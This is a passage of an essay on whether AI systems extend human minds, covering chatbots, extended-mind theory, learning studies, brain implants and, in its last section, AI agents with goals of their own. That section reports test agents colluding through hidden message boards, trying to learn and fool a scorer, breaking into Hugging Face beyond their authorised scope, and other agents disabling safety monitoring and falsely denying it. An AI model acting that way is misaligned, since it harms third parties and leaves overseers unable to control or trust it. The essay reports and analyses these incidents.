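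Treating the chatbot as an adviser works only if the user can judge the advice. Adhikari compares the user to a manager who hands tasks to a junior colleague. A manager who can't tell whether the work is correct is only approving it, even if it still feels like managing.

A good adviser also knows things independently and is willing to disagree. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, points out that people use a chatbot as a tool for thinking but also experience it as something like another person. When a married couple reminisce, each can correct the other, so their agreement is some evidence that they remember correctly. A chatbot's agreement can feel just as reassuring even when it has only elaborated on what the user typed. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who had clinically diagnosed delusions and spent weeks in December 2021 telling a companion chatbot about his plan to kill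 Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that he was well trained and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler thinks milder versions of this can happen to people who are not ill.

In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark describe Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by retrieving passages from a store of Clark's writings. The passages are outside the model, much as the museum's address was outside Otto's head, which raises the question of whether the model and the store together form an extended system. If they do, the language model is in Otto's position, and the extended mind thesis can be true without every extended system having a person at its centre.

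### Defining extension by what a person loses

Some philosophers and computer scientists have dropped the requirement of automatic endorsement. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, with at least the whole improvement disappearing when the extender is absent. If its absence leaves the person worse off than before they had it, the paper calls this atrophy.

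They use translation to distinguish extension from two other ways of using AI. A person who sends off a novel and gets it back in another language has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the machine's output and learns its techniques has internalised them and no longer needs the machine. In extension, which lies between the two, the translator works with the program sentence by sentence, gives it the easy passages and corrects it where it fails, and together they produce a better translation than either could alone.

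This describes careful chatbot use much better than the conditions for Otto's notebook do, since the translator constantly checks. But a test based on loss mainly measures dependence, which isn't enough to make something part of a mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold even count the sun as an extender for someone who navigates by it.

They also call the system's lack of autonomy "crucial". A program that pursues a task independently is a collaborator or a replacement, so their account doesn't support the idea that AI systems would still be extensions of us once they worked alone. They worry about who takes the blame. If a diagnostic program counts as part of the doctor, its manufacturer can say that any mistake was the doctor's. A ban on autonomous weapons would likewise still allow a soldier to do little more than carry out a machine's decisions.

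In a 2025 sequel, *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, Hernández-Orallo imagines a future in which AI has every human skill. He thinks it is risky to train people for jobs AI can't yet do, because there may soon be none left. Margondai and colleagues report his view that we must now assess people together with their AI systems. That makes sense for an employer who will always supply the system, but a school also needs to know what its pupils can do alone, if only because they will have to judge the system's answers.

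### When the system helps to form the intention

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think neither a notebook nor a conversation is the right model. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The colleague has helped to produce an opinion that is still the speaker's. The paper calls such cases "midtended", between intended and extended, and defines them as cases where a system's contributions become part of the process by which a person intentionally makes something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author.

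The more finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven, the closer the exchange is to midtended thinking. If a person types a request and gets back a complete letter, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify the exchange as conversation, so the woman writing to her landlord is not a case of midtended thinking. A programmer whose editor keeps completing each line comes closer, as do jazz musicians who respond to each other note by note. Systems also vary in how much of the user's life they draw on, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written and read.

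However, people can easily keep a sense of authorship over a choice that a system has steered, as another of their examples shows. A man in a restaurant wears glasses with a camera and a small speaker. He is having fish on a hot day and starts to order a white wine, "like...", when the speaker quietly gives him a name. The wine fits what the system has recorded of his tastes, and he may well enjoy it. Two others on the list would have suited him equally, but the system suggested this one because its maker had paid. A social media feed at least shows its user something he can respond to. The glasses supply the end of a sentence he has already begun, so he may never notice that there was a choice.

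Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that when people wrote with an opinionated language model, the opinions they expressed moved towards the model's, and the shift persisted afterwards. This is some evidence against the reply that people will still choose the aim when machines are better at everything else. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, cites the same result as a sign that people and AI systems are becoming integrated, but concedes that it may show only that people anchor on the first answer they see.

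### Gradual cognitive externalization

Zhao goes further than Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, arguing that an AI system that begins as a model of a person can become part of that person's mind. He starts from the instruction files that thousands of developers published in early 2026, which let an AI system imitate a colleague's way of writing, a supervisor's advice or a parent's manner. Most of these files are fixed descriptions, which Zhao doesn't count as part of anyone's mind. But he thinks they are an early stage of a process he calls gradual cognitive externalization, which is complete for a given mental function when the system meets three criteria.

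The first is adaptation in both directions. The system must learn how this particular user decides, and the user must come to think in ways that depend on this particular system, over at least six months. The second is functional equivalence, which means that the system performs the function nearly as well as the person, including in situations it has not met before. If *φ* measures performance from 0 to 1, Zhao requires

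*φ*(system) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × *φ*(person),

where *δ* reflects how much people differ from each other. Suppose people correctly predict 75 per cent of their own scheduling decisions for the next day, and this figure typically varies by 8 per cent between people. The system then has to predict 0.92 × 75, or 69 per cent, of a user's decisions. The third criterion is causal coupling. If an experimenter changes the state of the system at random, the user's thinking must change too, in a way that is specific to that user.

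By these criteria, Otto's notebook is only a tool because it never adapts to him. Zhao puts notebooks at the lowest of five levels of integration and personal AI assistants in the middle. These criteria therefore exclude the example that made the extended mind famous and favor the systems that fit the original conditions worst.

Zhao derives five predictions, among them that AI systems will predict users' decisions about as well as users do, and that long-term users will come to think in ways that reflect the AI. He also says what would refute his account, such as a system that matched everything a person did on familiar tasks but kept failing at related tasks the person found easy. His claims are more testable than those of most defenders of merging, but no study has yet measured all the conditions for mutual adaptation at once.

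It is also unclear whether meeting the criteria would make a system part of its user. Zhao considers the objection that an accurate model of the weather does not contain weather. He replies that a weather model is outside the atmosphere, whereas an AI system that influences its user and learns from the result is inside the process it models. But a secretary who has worked for the same manager for twenty years may predict her decisions, write in her style and influence what she does next. They have adapted to each other, but the secretary is still a separate person. Being inside the process is a form of coupling, and Adams and Aizawa's objection was that coupling doesn't make one thing part of another.

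A system can also become better at predicting a person because the person has changed. A scheduling assistant that keeps proposing meetings before noon will predict its user well once she has stopped objecting. Zhao asks researchers to show that a user and a system have grown closer than the user and an impersonal system would have. That would rule out a general drift towards average behaviour, but it wouldn't tell us whether the user or the system had changed.

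*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) starts from the idea that AI is becoming part of us, and argues that we can't make it safe by constraining it as an external system. It proposes that designers treat person and AI as one system in which each regulates the other, with the person responsible for goals and judgement. The paper also warns of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflection, and says that AI shapes attention before conscious thought begins, too early for ordinary oversight to catch. If this last claim is right, the user is badly placed to regulate the AI, and tests by outsiders become more important.

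### What people can do once the AI is gone

Experiments that take the AI away show what its users can still do alone, though not whether it was part of anyone's mind. The best known is in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, where nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time, others with a version that teachers had helped to prepare and that gave hints instead of answers, and a third group with only ordinary materials such as textbooks. All then took a test without AI.

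KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Students with a tutoring version solved 127 per cent more and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

These results fit Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition closely. Without the chatbot, the group that had received hints lost all of its improvement, and the group that had received answers lost more than it had gained. So both chatbots worked as extenders, and neither taught the students more than they would have learned from ordinary practice. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that easy access to answers can hinder learning. But the evidence comes from one school, a few sessions and a model that is now three years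 old. It also concerns mathematics that the students were still learning, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

According to *PAUSE* (2026), a much larger and longer 2026 study analysed 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so other changes may have contributed, but the drop in study time suggests that they learned less because they practised less.

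*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) received more attention, though its evidence is weaker. The study recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. It reported weaker connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 83 per cent of that group could not accurately quote from their own essay. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connectivity, a lasting effect that the paper called "cognitive debt".

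In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also noted that the brain measure counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a less active brain. In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had already written about, which may have affected the results. The search engine group could quote their essays just as well as the people without tools could, which counts against any general claim that relying on tools creates a cognitive debt.

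The failure to quote the essays is informative even if the brain measurements are not. A manager who signs a letter may be unable to quote it an hour later because her secretary composed it, even though nothing is wrong with her brain. Many of the people who used ChatGPT had probably outsourced their essays in the same way, which counts against calling this extended thinking.

There is less evidence about experienced professionals. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors' hospitals had introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study compared colonoscopies performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the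 later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

This might mean that the doctors had lost some of their skill. But there were only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though we would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection.

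Older technologies give some reason for optimism. In two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, calculators improved students' mathematical skills. In a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using their devices. But habitual users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. Margondai and colleagues think it is an open question whether generative AI will affect people as calculators did. It might not, because calculator users still have to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can compose the whole argument for them.

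Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation mostly kept their ability to fly by hand but got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Chatbot users may be most at risk of losing much the same skills, which they need to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

### The four questions for the chatbot

How much a person loses without a chatbot depends largely on what they could do before they had one. A lawyer who wrote contracts for twenty years before using AI would mostly lose time, while a student who has never solved an equation unaided would be unable to solve one. Neither would be as helpless as Otto without his notebook, unless they also kept their plans and records in the chatbot.

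A chatbot usually helps with whatever its user asks for, so it serves the user's purposes more directly than a feed does. But Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that the company also tunes the system to its own goals, and users can't tell how much unless trustworthy outsiders can inspect the system. The woman who wrote to her landlord couldn't know whether a law firm had paid for the advice to ask for a lower rent.

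She can easily check the fourteen days by looking up the law. Checking the rest of the letter is harder, because she would have to know which better arguments the chatbot left out. She could ask the chatbot to criticise its own draft, or ask a second one, and might well catch some mistakes, but she would still have to decide whether to believe the draft or the criticism.

An ordinary chatbot does nothing for its user between messages, but it doesn't depend on her and can answer millions of other people after she closes the window. Zhao describes firms that already go further, turning an employee's messages, procedures and past decisions into instructions for an AI system that replies to colleagues and approves requests on the employee's behalf. The company can leave the system running after the employee resigns.

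## Brain implants and the argument from bandwidth

Chatbot users have to type or speak and then read or listen to the reply, which Elon Musk thinks is far too slow. He founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and since then he has argued that people are already cyborgs whose biological and digital parts are badly connected. He thinks a brain implant that improved the connection would keep AI closer to what humans want. Whether he is right depends on how much faster an implant could make people communicate, and whether faster communication would give people and AI the same aims.

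### Musk's third layer

Musk set out the argument most fully in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He divided the mind into layers. In his account, the limbic system, an old part of the brain, produces desires for things such as food and sex. The cortex thinks and plans, and although it is much smarter, it spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the limbic system. Phones and computers are a third layer that adds to the cortex, so each of us is "actually already a cyborg". Many neuroscientists would find this picture of the brain too simple, but the argument requires only that something clever can serve something less clever.

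Musk worries that people can send very little information to their machines. A day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 words or symbols in a day, so he puts a person's average output at less than one bit per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An AI system might exchange trillions of bits per second. Musk said that even a benign one might get bored waiting for us, because it would be "like talking to a tree". With a fast enough link, the AI could serve the older layers as the cortex serves the limbic system, and humans would be its "source of will". He guessed that implants might reach a million bits per second in about five years.

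Even a person who exchanged a megabit per second would be a million times slower than a machine that exchanged a terabit, so by Musk's own comparison the person would still be rather like a tree. The link would have to help in some way other than letting people keep up.

### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people can handle, and arrived at roughly 10 bits per second for a wide range of activities. One of their examples is a typist who produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

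2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

People are about as slow when they only have to look as when they type, which suggests that the typist's fingers are not the problem. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so someone who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long looking as turning, but we would expect the turning to take much longer if their hands were slowing them down. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

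The senses gather about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why so little of this information affects what people do.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The paper lists rates from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects. This tenfold range is small compared with the increase of about 100,000 times that Musk hopes for.

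Musk's estimate of human output is compatible with theirs. Someone who says 15,000 words a day, at five bits each, averages about 0.9 bits per second over 24 hours. The average is low because people spend most of the day asleep, listening or with nothing to say, and an implant wouldn't change that.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through an implant, so he might as well use a telephone. They call the feeling that our minds contain far more than we can express "the Musk illusion". Because we could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, it seems to us that we could have them all at once.

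The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eyes already bring in information very fast, and a large part of the brain interprets it. A faster connection would therefore do little for thinking unless the brain improved as well.

Companies that make implants reply that 10 bits per second leaves out most of what a brain does. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* counts 14 groups of joints, each taking one of ten positions ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this overstates the rate because it assumes that every joint could take any position at any moment, regardless of the others. People also don't choose the angle of each knee as they walk. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", though he thought that rates could be much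 higher for unconscious processes such as walking (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)).

Paradromics is more convincing about experience. Reading a description of the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it, so a blind person may well want an implant that carries far more than 10 bits per second. That is a good reason to build such implants, but it doesn't mean anyone could use them to give instructions faster. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the company's head, Matt Angle, accepts that human perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits per second.

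*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) mostly supports Bostrom's position but also contains a better reply to it. It points out that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies. Plans might form in the brain faster than anyone can express them, and only experiments can establish whether they do. Software that predicts the next word could also save people some choices.

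Jiang expects real gains from this, but not of several orders of magnitude. The brain prepares words that a person then decides not to say, and responds to words the person is only reading. A decoded word therefore counts as something the person said only if they recognise and approve it, which they can do only as fast as they can make conscious choices. A system that skipped this confirmation could go faster, but some of its output would be guesses about the person rather than messages from them.

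### What implant users can do now

Neuralink says that able-bodied people use a computer mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and that several users of its brain implants have exceeded this rate (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). In October the company reported a new record of 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга*, 2026).

Other implants decode attempted speech. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, and he speaks through an implant from the University of California, Davis. PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer* reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and averaged 56 words a minute. In October, Neuralink announced a rate of 75 words a minute for one patient in the first week after surgery, with 5.8 per cent of the words wrong. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*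 (江流川, 2026) points out that the company had not said whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether it had set the sentences in advance, and that another university team had already reached 78 in 2023.

At five bits a word, we can roughly compare these results with ordinary human output and with Musk's forecast.

| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Harrell's speech | about 5 |
| Neuralink's speech patient | about 6 |
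| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8–10 |
| Fast typist | 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 |
| Musk's five-year forecast | 1,000,000 |

This is very good news for paralysed people. Zheng and Meister would also expect it, because people who bypass their hands do about as well as people who use them. But today's implants record from only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, so the equipment may still be limiting the rate. If implants with many more electrodes also levelled off near 10 bits per second, that would be much stronger evidence for their view. Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark of its own device, but this measures how much information the device collects, which can be far more than a person can express.

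The technology is still experimental. In late November 2026, Neuralink said that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work, but Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the regulator has not approved the implant itself. In January, Altman's Merge Labs was still a research laboratory without a product.

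Neuralink has also patented a design closer to a physical merger. Surgeons would place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and the neurons would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would carry signals to them (Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026)).

Current implants merge people with machines much less than some descriptions suggest. Ashlee Vance, in a *LIFE* magazine profile, calls Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and writes that he would have AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, and his implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. When he plays chess, he plans his own moves and uses the implant as a mouse. If he uses a chatbot, he still has to read its answers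 on a screen.

### Speed and shared aims

Even if Musk is right about the engineering and Neuralink reaches a megabit per second, an AI's goals might still differ from its users' goals. A divorcing couple can communicate quickly and still disagree about who gets the house. Faster communication helps mainly when two parties already want to cooperate and lack only information.

Musk relies here on his comparison with the cortex, which serves the limbic system even though it is cleverer. But the speed of the connection between them doesn't explain why the cortex serves the limbic system. Both grow from the same genes and die with the same body, so evolution favoured brains whose parts worked together to keep the body alive and reproducing. An AI system that a company trains and runs on its own computers does not depend on its user's survival and reproduction in this way.

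The third layer already serves other people as well as its user. Musk gave the dating app Tinder as an example of digital technology working for the limbic system, but the maker of a dating app may earn more from someone who keeps paying than from someone who finds a partner and leaves. An AI system that aimed only to keep the limbic system happy would be much like the social media feeds that Altman called misaligned.

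A link to the brain can also carry signals inwards. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes self-adjusting implants that some patients with movement disorders have. The implant continuously measures a brain rhythm, usually between 13 and 30 cycles per second, and changes its electrical stimulation accordingly. Each decision takes less than ten milliseconds, so the patient cannot approve it first and probably would not want to.

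Brain stimulation can greatly change how people live. Kenneally (2021), in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, describes a French study of patients two years after receiving brain implants. Sixty-five per cent had seen their marriage or relationship break down, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. The implants may not have caused all of this directly. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness, which the treatment then relieved. But if a device can have such effects unintentionally, a company or an AI system might be able to produce them on purpose.

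If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster link would also help the machine more than the person. The machine could read much more from the brain, including moods and preferences that the person had not chosen to reveal. The person could still examine only about 10 bits per second of what the machine sent back.

An order to stop an AI needs only one bit, which people can already send, and the harder problem is getting the system to obey. A defender of Musk could still say that a faster link would help people correct AI in an emergency. Jiang lists error signals among the things an implant can detect, and a system that picked up its user's alarm straight away might stop sooner than one that had to wait for a typed message.

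### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had a brain implant that she came to regard as part of herself. Before she received it, she could not go to the supermarket alone (Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*). She had a seizure about once a week and could not predict when. During one, she fell down a flight of stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib.

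In November 2010, at 49, she joined the first human trial of a device from the company NeuroVista. Kenneally describes how a surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of the woman's brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in her chest, which sent the signals to a unit she carried. After the system had recorded perhaps half a dozen of her seizures, researchers tuned its software to her brain, and a red light came on about 15 minutes before a seizure was due. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home to bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, and the seizures stopped.

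"We were calibrated together," she said. "We became one." After spending 70 million dollars, NeuroVista could not find more investors, so the implant had to be removed in 2013. Six years later, she wept when Kenneally asked her about it. She said coming home without the device had felt like leaving part of herself behind. In a 2023 case report, Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook asked whether removing such a device might violate a person's human rights.

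This is some of the best evidence for the part reading of "already merged". Unlike Otto, who is imaginary, Leggett was a real patient, and researchers had tuned her device to her own brain activity. She always had it with her and routinely acted on its warnings, much as Otto relies on his notebook. But her testimony is about her sense of who she was, not where her thinking took place. A widow may also say that she has lost part of herself, and we don't conclude that her husband was part of her mind.

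Other patients in the trial felt differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues studied six of them in *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), and the title reflects the range of their reactions. Hannah Galvin, who was 22 when she joined, told Kenneally that it felt as if someone else were inside her head. The device was correctly warning her of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about, and she became depressed. She was very relieved when it was removed. Clark could say that the device was part of Leggett but not of Galvin, because only Leggett came to rely on it. If so, putting a machine inside someone's body isn't enough to make it part of that person.

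Musk hopes that implants will keep AI under human control, but Leggett did not control her own implant, whether or not it was part of her. She lost it after its maker ran out of money. Her doctors were sympathetic and let her keep it for as long as they could, but with the company gone, nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Zheng and Meister note that the main retinal implant companies also went out of business, but left patients with the abandoned hardware still in their eyes. The law has not settled who should own such devices, and *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep their rights over a device that has become part of somebody's body.

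### The four questions for the implant

If Arbaugh lost his implant, he would have to go back to tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Harrell would lose much more, because he uses his implant to work full time (Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). A healthy person who used an implant to control a computer could go back to using a mouse.

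Arbaugh's and Harrell's implants serve their users' purposes, since they move a cursor or produce words as the user intends. An implant that stimulates the brain is harder to judge because it may change what its user wants. If a patient is delighted with a new setting, the stimulation itself might be causing part of that delight.

Harrell can check a sentence by comparing it with what he meant to say. In controlled testing, he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. Leggett could not check her warnings this way, because she had no other sign that a seizure was coming. She could have tested a warning by not taking her medication and waiting 15 minutes to see whether a seizure came.

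All of these implants need a brain to read or stimulate, but their software is less tied to one person. Neuralink has trained its decoder on 50,000 hours of brain signals (Jin 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*), so recordings from early users may keep helping later users even after the early users' implants are removed.

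## AI agents with goals of their own

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards an objective with little human direction. It does most of its work while its user is busy with something else, whereas an implant that moves a cursor acts only when its user thinks of moving it. Suppose a man asks an agent to find him cheaper car insurance. An hour later, it has compared eleven policies, cancelled his old one and paid for a new one with his card. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes how agents can use a customer's credentials in this way. The man chose the aim, but the agent decided how to achieve it, including whether to cancel the old policy before buying the new one.

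If some of an agent's aims are not its user's, it is hard to see how the agent could be part of the user's mind.

### What "own goals" means

Calling a system an agent doesn't tell us much about its goals. One definition in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) covers any program in which a language model's output controls the order of the steps. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers generally define agency more loosely than people who study humans do. It quotes definitions ranging from anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat, to a system that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".

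A system's own goals are those it pursues unasked or against its user's wishes. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests that we can attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us describe and predict its behaviour, without first deciding whether it has a mind. The description is more apt the more reliably the system adapts to different circumstances to reach the same result. For example, a clockwork mouse that meets a wall keeps pushing against it, while a real mouse looks for a way round.

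Ward also points out that a system trained with rewards need not adopt the reward as its goal. We therefore can't learn a system's goals by reading its instructions or the scoring rules from its training. The best evidence comes from cases in which a system persistently works toward something other than what its instructions specify.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a specific program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

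METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Within hours they could produce the right proof for any task without solving it. They believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues there, and got deep into its systems. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the proof, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

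To study the agents' motives, METR had AI tools classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, which seemed to be the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives often overlapped.

The analyst Brian Jackson was partly right that the agents were still working on an assigned task, since they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. But OpenAI had not asked them to pass it by any available means, and the agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the test target. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its "peers [were] doing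 it". METR found at most six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human. By the definition above, the agents had a goal of their own, which was to pass the test by cheating.

The help they gave each other is even harder to describe as part of the assignment. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to get information for the others. One promised to do this and then tried to put it off for two hours. When another agent pressed it to keep its promise, it wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. METR isn't certain that it went ahead. We should be careful in interpreting such language, because models learn to write from people. Many of these agents also had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised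 communication began as a habit from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Whatever the cause, hundreds of agents spent days on projects that nobody at OpenAI had requested.

The behaviour also persisted despite an obstacle, as Ward's test requires. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the software that agents had been using to exchange messages, which wiped an earlier message board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. However, OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests that the goals appear under certain conditions, such as an impossible task and plenty of time, and are not fixed across all settings.

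Other incidents suggest this was not an isolated event. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more at the major AI companies. In October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)), and the two can look the same from the outside.

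### Whose minds the agents could have extended

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a hard case for the claim that AI agents are extensions of people. If they extended anyone, it was presumably the engineers who started the tests. But unlike Otto, who consulted his notebook all the time and believed what he read in it, the engineers neither read the agents' messages nor relied on them. They would also have objected to the agents' plan.

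The agents do not seem to have extended the mind of OpenAI as a whole, if a company can have one, because OpenAI needed an investigation to discover what they knew. One team there had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the problems in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

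The agents fit the thesis better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the files in which agents store facts and past interactions to a notebook, and OpenAI found that the unauthorised messages often began as notes that one agent had left as a kind of external memory. Other agents then found the notes and started using them. The agents could easily reach the message board and often acted on what they read there without checking it. However, after problems with impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages so that others could verify them, and on Clark's view a notebook that needs such precautions is no longer part of the mind. If anyone's memory extended into the message board, it was the agents', which doesn't support the idea that the agents were part of us.

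### Another person's memory as part of one's own mind

Something can have its own aims and still contribute to another mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs, such as which meals the customer likes, and that a secretary or an accountant might hold other beliefs for the people they work for. The waiter may also want to sell the last of the halibut. But only his memory of what the customer likes is a candidate for being part of the customer's mind. The plan to sell the halibut is his own, even if he carries it out by recommending fish to the customer.

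The same division applies to AI agents. An agent's record of a user's appointments may be part of her mind, as the contacts list on her phone may be, but a plan she has never heard of and would reject is not. Some of the agent's goals might also be part of her mind. For example, she might tell it to put money aside each month for a trip to Lisbon and then forget about it. The agent stores her desire, much as the notebook stores Otto's belief, as long as she would still want the trip when reminded.

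Drawing on interviews with eight women who used activity trackers, Duus, Cooray and Page (2018) argue in *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* that a device can extend a person's thinking and express agency at the same time. By agency they mean influence on what happens, leaving aside will and intention. A steep staircase has agency in this sense, so their argument doesn't show that something with a rival goal can be part of its user.

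### If the agent is a part of its user

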